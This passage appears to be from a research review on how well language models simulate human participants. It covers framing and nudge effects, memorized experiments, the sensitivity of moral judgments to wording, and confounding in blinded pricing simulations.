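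An adviser should ignore the frame. A patient shouldn't get different advice because a doctor mentioned a 20% risk of failure instead of an 80% chance of success. But if a health agency uses a model that ignores the frame to test which of two leaflets will persuade more people to accept a treatment, it will conclude that the wording makes no difference, and it may print the less persuasive one. This error is a missed shift, caused by the same resistance to framing that is desirable in an adviser.

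Neither reasoning models nor conversational models are good stand-ins for people. In Ge and colleagues' study, the choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a perfect payoff maximizer, while people's correlated at only 0.14. No leading model of either kind correlated above 0.42 with people's choices. Replacing stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs made all of the leading models more human-like, so how a scenario presents its odds matters as well as the choice of model.

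Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, recommend base models because further training gives chat models a single helpful voice. They simulated a game in which a player divides money with a stranger. In one human study, Democrats gave fellow Democrats 0.66 more than they gave Republicans. With the base version of Qwen 2.5 72B, this gap was 0.72 when the personas had long life stories and 1.66 when they consisted of demographic questions and answers. Life stories didn't give the closest match in every comparison, but this result shows that a model can sometimes get the size of an effect roughly right.

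### Defaults, suggestions and the status quo

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without taking any option away. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight models on a game that people had already played. Players choose one of several baskets, each holding an unknown number of prizes of different values, and can pay to look inside before choosing. In some rounds the game first offers them a default basket, which they can accept or decline.

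People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when the game didn't offer it as the default and 88% when it did. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 33% to 99%. Without the nudge, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini resembled people, but with it they took the default almost every time. o3-mini is a reasoning model, so the steadiness that Ge and colleagues found in such models doesn't seem to extend to defaults.

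Other nudges gave less uniform results. When the game suggested a basket at the start of a round, 37% of people took it, compared with 62% to 99% for the models. When the suggestion came after players had chosen, 34% of people switched to it. Most models switched more often, but o3-mini switched only 15% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 13%. Models stayed sensitive to nudges when they were asked to reason step by step or shown examples of games played by people, though the examples made some models search the baskets more like people do.

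Accepting the default was sensible because it was the basket with the most prizes. When the game offered a default, GPT-4o mini's average earnings rose from 143 points to 180, while people's rose from 161 to 175. As with framing, the model used a good strategy but did not closely imitate how people play.

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B the detailed psychological profile of one real person and had it play the default game. Acceptance of the default rose from 68% without the profile to 84% with it, close to the human 88%. In rounds without the nudge, the share choosing the same option rose from 25% to about the human figure of 51%. Both rates became much more realistic, but the effect of the nudge (the difference between them) hardly improved. It went from 43 points to about 33, compared with 37 in people. The paper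 calls this result preliminary.

The wording of a nudge also changes its effect. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested pre-filled amounts in two games about cooperation. Models followed the pre-filled amount more when the prompt seemed to instruct them to use it than when it only permitted them to. The wording mattered more than which model was playing, so results from a single prompt can't show how susceptible a model is to defaults in general.

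Horton and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of this kind, a status-quo experiment, first on GPT-3 and later on newer models. They created 24 personas with different views on road safety and showed each of them the budget question four times, each time presenting a different split as the current budget. The model could not notice the change, as a person would, because it has no memory of earlier runs. Calling a split the status quo multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only by 1.4 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company.

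### One game, different cover stories

People respond to how a situation is presented as well as to the payoffs game theorists use to describe it. In one well-known experiment, people played the same game differently depending on whether it was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community effort.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 5 points each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other earns 2. A player earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (10 rather than 5) or defects (3 rather than 2), but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

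*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on several games of this type, using five cover stories. According to *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025), GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story and showed little strategic reasoning, while GPT-4 reasoned mainly from the payoffs. Robinson and Burden criticize the study for using only five fixed stories and for showing the models the payoff table, which reveals that the task is a game.

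*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) uses published results for three models and four games to estimate how the story around a game affects the models' choices. A story about sharing with friends raised cooperation by 31 points compared with one about business, even after a deliberately cautious downward adjustment. The figures are only a rough guide because they are reconstructed from earlier work, not measured in new runs.

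Adding numerical payoffs to a story can make models choose more selfishly. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios, 14 models chose the self-interested option 7.7 points more often on average and the option with the best joint outcome 10.6 points less often. Given only the payoffs, most models defected. Researchers who present a conflict as a payoff table may therefore find models more selfish than researchers who describe it in words. These results don't show how people would act, so a simulation should use the instructions that human participants read, including the table only if they saw it.

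### Memorized experiments

The disease problem, like famous moral dilemmas, appears in many textbooks and articles, often along with its results. A model that answers it as people did in 1981 may be repeating those results, in which case its success is little evidence that it would match people on a new scenario. Researchers rarely check whether it would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 simulation studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios.

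One check is to change the content of a famous problem but keep its structure. Imperatrice and colleagues did this with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each. On the original framing task, Jev chose the sure option in every run under gain wording and in 97% of runs under loss wording, so its choices showed almost none of the human effect. Its probabilities did move in the human direction, with loss wording raising the gamble's probability by 34 points. On an edited version, loss wording lowered it by 11 points, so the human-like reaction appeared only on the familiar version.

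A second check is to vary whether the prompt names the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, combined this with invented content, such as a logistics failure instead of a disease outbreak. In gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the framing effect appeared only when the prompt named it, and it was larger with the invented content. Memorized sentences can't easily explain that, but general knowledge of what framing experiments find could. Naming the experiment also mattered in Bose's test of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants hear other people give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. With invented symbols in place of Asch's lines, the figure fell to 39%.

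Altered versions of a familiar problem can be hard to interpret because they often change more than its familiarity. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's study, nearly all of their remaining framing gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. The models may have recognized the textbook problem or reacted to the mention of death, which the other scenarios lacked. The two outbreak versions also may not read as describing the same outcome, since "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated.

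Horton and colleagues tested a broader set of variations on their snow shovel question. They had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday, and ten more meant to produce different answers. They also translated the original into ten languages. Right-leaning personas still judged price increases more leniently in both sets of rewritten scenarios, but the pattern was less regular in translation. The results from the rewritten scenarios make it unlikely that the models were only repeating the shovel example, though their answers may still have reflected a political stereotype.

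A model may not reproduce a study's results even if the study was in its training text. Horton and colleagues also simulated a 2002 experiment on dividing money, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. Models given no personas made quite different choices from the original participants.

### Stating both probabilities

To reduce framing effects, Zhang and colleagues tested a simple method they call probability canonicalization. The prompt states both the chance of success and the chance of failure instead of only one, as in "an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure".

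Researchers gave 32 scenarios to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could recommend an action, advise against it or say they were uncertain. With everyday wording, switching between success and failure framing changed the recommendation in 34.2% of cases. Stating the probabilities of both success and failure reduced this to 6.7%, close to the 7.1% rate at which models changed their answer when given the same prompt again. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the framing was less effective, at 22.8%. In the wider study of seven models, 98% of the changes were between a definite recommendation and "uncertain", and only about 2% reversed the advice. The study measured only whether the advice was consistent, so a model that always gave the same bad advice would also do well.

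Canonicalization, which here means stating both the deaths and the survivors, is usually unsuitable for simulating people's reactions. A researcher who wants to know how people react to "400 people will die" can't find out by adding that 200 will live, because the human participants read only the first statement. The addition would bring the model's shift close to zero while the human shift stayed the same, so the model would go from overreacting to the framing to underreacting. Canonicalization suits a simulated survey only when the human questionnaire also states both figures.

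## Do models respond to what a scenario means or to how it is written?

Moral scenarios allow a broader test than gain and loss wordings because changing one word can turn a cruel act into a kind one, and rewriting the whole scenario can leave the act unchanged. Some models fail by barely reacting to a change in meaning, and some by changing their verdict when only the presentation changes.

### When the meaning changes and the ratings don't

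In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short moral scenarios that people had already rated. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.95, which encouraged the idea that models could replace human participants. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model did well because its training text contained many similar sentences, a concern that also applies to the disease problem. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. They then had 374 people in the US rate either the original or the reworded set on a scale from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

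Four models without personas rated both sets ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. These are five of the 30 pairs:

| Change to the scenario | People, before and after | GPT-4o mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying "things for themselves" / "food for their children" | 2.56 / -0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
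| Cuts off an elder's beard to "shame" / "shave" him | -2.94 / 0.48 | -3.90 / -3.82 |
| Campaigns to release "wrongfully" / "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 / -1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Sets traps to kill "stray cats" / "rats" | -2.78 / 1.24 | -3.96 / -1.59 |
| "Broke" / "took" a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | -2.30 / -1.16 | -3.94 / -2.59 |

People's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 scenarios, and GPT-4o mini's on none. The other models moved further, but still much less than people:

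| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Even the lower correlations overstate how well the models responded to the changes in wording. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.52 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, so giving it the new wording raised the correlation by only 0.01. Llama 3.1 70B gained a little more, from 0.55 to 0.64. Centaur's extra training on human responses gave it no clear advantage over Llama.

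Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalize to text that looks like their training text, not to text with a similar meaning. Their results support this only in part. A model that responded only to appearance would not have softened its rating of the traps by more than two points, and Llama and Centaur moved about half as far as people did. Underreaction to changes in meaning describes these results better than blindness to them. The models may also have read some edits as typos, since "shave" is one letter away from "shame", although the instructions stated that strange wordings were not errors, and "food for their children" is not a plausible typo.

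GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so current models may do better on these scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, some of them newer, on dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would help someone. They spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly or replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same changes moved answers by 8 to 12 points on average.

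Human and model shifts were similar in size but often occurred in different places. People reacted most strongly to personal relationships, and most models to the benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts across the 20 dilemmas correlated with the human ones at 0.40 for benefits, 0.20 for suffering and 0.09 for relationships. With only 20 dilemmas, these correlations are imprecise, but none suggests a close match.

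### When the meaning stays and the verdict moves

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) collected 2,939 of these posts and asked four models who was at fault. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited versions and found the central conflict intact in all of them.

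The study also changed the evaluation protocol, meaning the instructions and the way the model had to reply. These are the shares of verdicts that changed:

| Change | Average of four models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Point of view and forum language | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Persuasive additions | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
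| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% | 47–69% |

(The system prompt is a separate block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.)

The surface edits probably did change some verdicts, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute their effect largely to randomness because repeated runs of the unedited posts disagreed 8.3% of the time. That figure counts every post on which at least one of three runs differed, while the 7.5% for edited posts compares a single new run with the majority verdict of three. A single run has fewer chances to differ, so the fair benchmark is lower than 8.3%. For GPT-4.1, verdicts differed after surface edits 7.3% of the time, well above even the study's own benchmark of 3.9% for that model.

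Much of the point-of-view effect may come from removing the signs that a text is a forum post, rather than from changing who tells the story. Replacing "I" with "the main person" changed 27.3% of verdicts. A second rewrite kept the first person but removed the forum's language, so that "AITA" became "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21.3%. People might also judge a story differently when someone else tells it, but the study has no human verdicts on the edited posts.

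The persuasive additions are harder still to judge because they add information. When a post mentioned that other people blamed the narrator, verdicts moved toward blaming the narrator too, which could be reasonable. But verdicts also tended to move that way when the narrator claimed to be innocent. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him.

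Moving the instructions to the system prompt has no counterpart in a human survey, so the resulting changes are errors. The 22.5% figure may overstate how common they are, though, because the study's protocol figures come from 100 posts chosen to represent the four main verdicts equally. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The 100 posts therefore include an unusually large share whose verdicts change easily, which weakens the study's conclusion that the protocol matters more than the content.

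Some of the changes behind the 55% figure are probably sorting errors. Without instructions, models gave free-form advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed only 66% of the time. Sorting errors are unlikely to explain all the changes, since the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. Four reasoning models given the protocol test were not clearly more consistent.

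### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

Relabeling the options can reverse a study's findings about a model's moral preferences. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave several models such scenarios in 2024 and concluded that they mostly shared human priorities, such as saving humans over pets. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

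When the options were labeled with letters, Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Always choosing the same option should show no preference if each option is equally likely to spare, say, the larger group. But the program that generated the scenarios distributed most features unevenly. Where the groups differed in size, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always picks the first option therefore appears to favor saving more lives, and one that always picks the second appears to favor saving fewer, even if the people involved have no effect on either model's choice.

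Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested more models. Some preferences disappeared, but larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 kept several. They then gave four open models 16 versions of each prompt, with different labels, orders, separators and small changes to the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of scenarios, though some of the inconsistency is random variation.

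How much the format mattered depended on the choice. When the two groups differed only in species, Llama 3.1 70B's answers changed with the format in 16% of scenarios on average, compared with 70% when they differed only in gender. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, the model chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the task. The format mattered most when the scenario gave the model little reason to prefer one option, which is often true of survey questions. Similarly, in the forum study, edits changed more verdicts on posts where a model's repeated runs already disagreed.

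### Why a high correlation hides both failures

On the original scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' study, a model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings without making fine distinctions between acts. People rated 16 of the acts between 2.40 and 3.40 on average and the other 14 between -3.49 and -1.96, with none in between. A rater that gave +4 to every act in the first group and -4 to every act in the second would also correlate with people at 0.99. To match people this closely, a model only has to recognize whether a sentence sounds good or bad, and "pays off their debts" sounds good whatever comes after it.

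A more varied set of scenarios would make the correlation harder to achieve, but it still would not show whether a model ignores changes in meaning or gives new answers when the labels change. Detecting either failure requires comparing two versions of a scenario, and the original ratings cover only one. A model could match people perfectly on 464 scenarios and still have either failure. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the unedited dilemmas. But when the dilemmas were edited, the shifts in its answers correlated with those in people's answers at 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

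Matching average ratings can also hide differences in how models and people interpret the same act. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who either reports fraudulent billing or keeps quiet. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across these situations as people did, but they portrayed the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

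### A pair of edits

A better test gives each scenario one edit that should change the answer and one that should not. In the beard scenario, changing "shame" to "shave" alters one letter but turns an insult into a service, while changing it to "humiliate" replaces the whole word but keeps the insult. A model that responds to meaning should react to "shave", while one that responds to wording might react more to "humiliate".

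In this example, only the human shift for "shave" is real. The other figures are invented:

| | Shift for "shave" | Shift for "humiliate" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +3.4 | 0.0 | |
| Model A | +3.0 | +0.1 | Follows the meaning |
| Model B | +0.1 | 0.0 | Ignores both edits |
| Model C | +3.0 | +2.7 | Reacts to almost any edit |
| Model D | +0.1 | +2.7 | Reacts to the wording but not the meaning |

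With only the "shave" edit, Model C would look as good as Model A. With only the "humiliate" edit, Model B would.

Studies of recent models have tended to run only half of this test. Sauter and Schirmer made only changes that should matter, and acknowledge that they had no morally irrelevant edits for comparison. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) made only changes that should not matter. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Each model's lists with and without distractions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated scenarios.

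This is encouraging, but a model can list the same features and still reach a different verdict. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would pass, as Model B does with "humiliate".

Researchers should also have people rate both edits, because a researcher's guess about which changes matter can be wrong. In one of Schröder and colleagues' rewordings, someone helps a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection instead of across it. People still rated this as fairly ethical, at 1.76, perhaps because some missed the change. A simulated subject should rate it much the same, even though a more careful reader might condemn it. Schröder and colleagues used random assignment, which keeps participants from seeing both versions and noticing the difference.

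Researchers should also run the unedited and edited scenarios at the same time, because a model's answers to an identical prompt can change within days. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave GPT-4o the same trolley problem prompt in two batches, nine days apart. The share of "yes" answers, which favored sacrificing one person to save several, fell from 30% to 14%. If the second batch had used a reworded prompt, the drop would have looked like an effect of the wording.

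## Why can changing one detail of a scenario change what the model assumes about the rest?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people would still buy a 12-pack of Coca-Cola if its price doubled from about $8 to $16. In an experiment with people, the researcher shows each price to a randomly chosen group. Seeing the higher price doesn't change how much a participant earns or what they paid for Coca-Cola last month. Random assignment also makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers comes from the price or from chance.

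A simulated subject has no income or shopping history until the model fills them in, openly or implicitly, from the prompt. For example, a price of $16 for a 12-pack of drinks suggests an expensive store where other drinks cost more too. A researcher who changes only the price may therefore get answers for a different shopper in a different place. Gui and Toubia (2025) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that such unstated assumptions are confounders, because they vary with the treatment (here the price) and also affect the outcome.

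They trace the problem to blinded prompts, which present one version of a scenario without revealing that the researcher is varying anything. Blinding is good practice with people, who may change their behavior if they guess what a study is about. Researchers have carried it over to most simulations.

### The pricing study

Gui and Toubia chose a top-selling product from each of 40 grocery categories, such as soft drinks, cat food and batteries, and looked up its regular price on Walmart's website. They tested each product at 11 prices, from zero to double in steps of 20% of the regular price. GPT-4o mini answered 50 times for each combination of product and price, for a total of 22,000 purchase decisions. The researchers also recruited 1,000 people in the US, kept 991 of them, and asked each about all 40 products at randomly drawn prices.

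Before asking the model about purchases, researchers had it fill in blanks about the shopper's situation. The higher the current price, the higher the price the model filled in for the customer's last purchase. It also filled in more days until the product expired and a higher price for a competing product. These are sensible guesses about real stores, where a product that is expensive today was probably expensive last month. In an experiment, though, the price a researcher picks today can't change what a customer paid in the past.

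The purchase decisions were also odd. As the price rose, the share of buyers fell among people, but the model's share first rose and then fell, even excluding the price of zero. A company that trusted the simulation might raise a low price to attract customers.

The two findings are consistent, but they come from separate prompts, so they don't prove that the model's guesses about past and competing prices caused the strange demand curve. Other unstated assumptions may have contributed. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the simulation with GPT-4o and had it write out its reasoning first. The curve again rose and then fell. At a price of zero, the model wrote that the price was probably a mistake and declined to buy, which explains the start of the curve but not the rest of its shape.

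### Seeing a price and setting a price

Statisticians distinguish P(Y | D) from P(Y | do(D)). The first is the probability of an outcome Y, such as a purchase, among cases where D, such as a high price, happens to occur. The second, which an experiment measures, is the probability of Y when someone sets D from outside, whatever the circumstances.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Half of all shoppers are in supermarkets and half at stadium kiosks. Supermarkets charge the high price 10% of the time, and kiosks 90%.

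| | Buy at the low price | Buy at the high price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket shoppers | 50% | 20% | -30 |
| Kiosk shoppers | 80% | 60% | -20 |
| Everyone, prices as they occur: P(Y \| D) | 53% | 56% | +3 |
| Everyone, prices set at random: P(Y \| do(D)) | 65% | 40% | -25 |

The high price drives away customers in both places. But 90% of the people who see it are at kiosks, where thirsty fans buy more at any price, so 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60% = 56% of those who see it buy. If a researcher sets prices at random, half of the people who see the high price are in supermarkets, and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40% buy. Someone who looked only at ordinary sales would conclude that raising the price gains a few customers, when it actually loses a quarter of all shoppers.

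Language models learn mostly from observational data, in which high prices appear alongside the kinds of places that charge them. Gui and Toubia therefore think it plausible that a model treats a blinded prompt as a question about P(Y | D), the distribution of outcome Y when D is observed.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), a team largely from Google DeepMind, extended the argument to any treatment in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They show that the simulated effect equals the effect on a fixed population plus a bias caused by a change in who the simulated people are. In the example, the effect on a fixed population is -25 points and the bias is +28, which gives the misleading +3. A negative bias would have exaggerated the effect instead.

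### Simulated people who change with the treatment

Lin and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, for this change of population. In one test, each persona consisted only of an age and a sex. The model read either that many people consider border security a top concern or that immigrants contribute to the economy. It then rated how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be for the government.

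In separate runs, the researchers replaced that last question with one about the simulated person's race, citizenship, party or ideology. They call these answers negative control outcomes, meaning outcomes the treatment shouldn't affect. Reading a sentence about immigration can't change anyone's race, so if the simulated answers about race differ between the two statements, the model is no longer simulating the same group of people.

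To measure the distance between the two response distributions, the researchers added up the gaps for each answer and halved the total. If 50% of the simulated people were Republicans, 30% Democrats and 20% independents after one statement, and 30%, 50% and 20% after the other, the distance would be (20 + 20 + 0) / 2 = 20 points. The measured distances were substantial across the models. In a second test, the simulated person discussed a book or movie with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. The simulated population changed there too, but the amount varied widely between models, and two models showed very little change when the subject was a movie.

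Some of that distance is noise, because the measure is above zero even when two batches of answers differ only by chance. Some of the controls were also weaker than race and citizenship. They included five other policy questions, one of which asked how high a priority dealing with terrorism should be. Real people might well answer that question differently after reading about national security. The study also didn't test the statements on human participants of its own, so it shows that simulated people change with the treatment but doesn't measure how far the resulting effects are from human ones.

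Human survey participants also draw conclusions about details the researcher left out, as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. For example, if a scenario describes a country as a democracy, participants change their beliefs about where in the world it is. Similarly, a shopper who sees Coca-Cola at $16 may suppose Pepsi is expensive in that store.

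If human answers are the standard, a model isn't wrong to make the same assumption people make. Gui and Toubia didn't ask their human respondents to guess the competing price, so nobody knows how much of the model's shift on that question was error. The shift in past prices is harder to justify, because a new price may change what people believe about a store but can't change what prices were in the past.

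### Why more detail helps and then hurts

One remedy is to state the circumstances so the model doesn't have to infer them. When Gui and Toubia tried this with 500 demographic personas per product, the simulated demand curve came closer to the human one but didn't match it.

For Coca-Cola, they then also stated that a similar product from another brand cost $8.26, which was Coca-Cola's own regular price. The simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real customers are less uniform, since some prefer Coca-Cola and others don't look at the rival's price. Stating the rival's price stopped the model from guessing it, but also made the simulated choices depend only on how Coca-Cola's price compared with it.

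Consumer researchers call this focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question draws attention to. It is a particular problem in simulations because a detail such as income has to go into the prompt, where it can change the simulated subject's choice. A researcher studying people can record their income and adjust for it in the analysis, after they have made their choices.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a less abrupt version of the step. Its simulated shoppers chose between Pampers diapers and a rival brand, Huggies, which cost 30 cents. They almost always bought Pampers when it cost less than Huggies. Above 30 cents, demand for Pampers generally declined but never reached zero. Some change in demand at the rival's price is reasonable when shoppers are choosing between two brands. The Coca-Cola result is stranger because the question was only whether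 to buy Coca-Cola.

To see how much detail is too much, Gui and Toubia used a panel of people who had answered the same pricing questions and also taken a range of psychological tests. They described these people to the model with 14 details at first and added more in stages, up to 30. An error of 0.225 means that the simulated share of buyers was off by 22.5 points on average:

| Details in the persona | Added since the row above | Mean absolute error |
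|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics, religious attendance and politics | 0.225 |
| 15 | How easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 17 | Two measures of impatience | 0.099 |
| 18 | Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 21 | Loss aversion, financial literacy, numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Mental accounting, decision style, minimalism, environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

Gui and Toubia suggest that the error rose again because of focalism, as the model gave weight to traits that hardly affect cat food purchases. That is plausible, but they added the details in only one order, so the effect of the number of details can't be separated from the effect of their content. One score about spending produced nearly all of the improvement, and the largest single increase in error came when they added risk aversion. Even with all 30 details, the error was lower than with the original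 14. The results support choosing relevant details more than they support keeping personas short.

Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that the relevance of the added details matters. In several models, adding region, income, education and marital status to the persona at first made the simulated population change more between the two immigration statements. Then adding religion and answers to questions about the topic reduced the change.

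To choose the values, the researchers asked the simulated person for each missing detail under both statements, picked one answer at random and put it in the persona for both. They repeated this with further details and checked the negative controls each time. The method reduced the change in population in the survey test, but often did little for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the conversations about books and movies. The estimated treatment effects changed at first and then settled, which suggests that the change in population had been distorting them. A stable estimate can still be wrong if the persona lacks an important detail.

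### Ambiguous prompts

Gui and Toubia give the problem a formal definition. A prompting strategy *s* is a rule that turns each question *q* a researcher might have into a prompt *s*(*q*). The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt:

*s*(*q*₁) = *s*(*q*₂) = *p*, where the correct answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ differ.

For example, *q*₁ might be what customers do when a researcher sets the price at $16, and *q*₂ what they do in stores where the price happens to be $16. A blinded strategy turns both into the same prompt, which describes a 12-pack at $16 and asks whether the customer buys it.

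A model *f* gives one response distribution for each prompt. If *f*(*p*) = *a*₁, the model answers *q*₁ correctly but *q*₂ incorrectly, because *a*₂ differs from *a*₁. In the stadium example, a model could return 40% or 56% for the high price, but no single prompt can produce both. This is true of any model, regardless of its capability or the amount of training data.

The proof doesn't show which of the two questions a model will answer. The idea that models tend to answer *q*₂ is a guess based on their training data, though the pricing study gives it some support. The proof also doesn't rule out a model that always answers *q*₁ correctly from a blinded prompt. Such a model would get *q*₂ wrong, but that wouldn't affect the results of a researcher who runs only experiments.

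Blinded simulations can do well. Gui and Toubia classify one study of 70 US experiments as blinded. In that study, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, although the predictions were generally too large.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily make a prompt less ambiguous. In one of Gui and Toubia's examples, a customer has just read an article about sugar and health and sees Coca-Cola with its sugar content, its price and a soda tax. The researcher might be testing the effect of the price, the article or the sugar label. These are different questions with different correct answers, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the researcher is asking.

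### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's solution is unblinding, which means describing the experiment in the prompt. They compared two sets of standing instructions:

| | Blinded prompt | Unblinded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model's role | A customer | An expert in predicting customer behavior |
| How the price came about | Not stated | Drawn at random |
| Range of possible prices | Not stated | Lowest and highest price given |
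| What the customer knows | Not stated | Sees one price and doesn't know it is random |

With the unblinded prompt, GPT-4o mini's mean absolute error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. The error also fell for every other GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%.

Unblinding improves accuracy a lot, but the blinded prompt was very inaccurate to begin with. Its error was above 0.5, the most anyone could be off by if they guessed "50% will buy" for every product and price. The unblinded error of 0.397 is still well above the 0.225 that the same model reached with demographic personas and no disclosure. The two figures come from different groups of people, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that unblinding can replace a good persona.

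The researchers also tested unblinding together with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They trained GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products, such as drinks and snacks, and tested it on a fourth. In another version, they added 10,000 purchase records from Amazon to the training data. These records are misleading training data because they include no cases in which someone decided not to buy.

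| Training data | Prompt used for the survey data in training | Error, blinded test prompt | Error, unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey answers | Blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey answers | Unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey answers and Amazon records | Blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey answers and Amazon records | Unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the reduction in error came from training on human survey answers, which cut it to 0.134 even with both stages blinded. Unblinding both stages reduced it further, to 0.113. Unblinding mattered more when the Amazon records were added. The fully blinded model's error rose from 0.134 to 0.233, while the fully unblinded model's rose only from 0.113 to 0.120.

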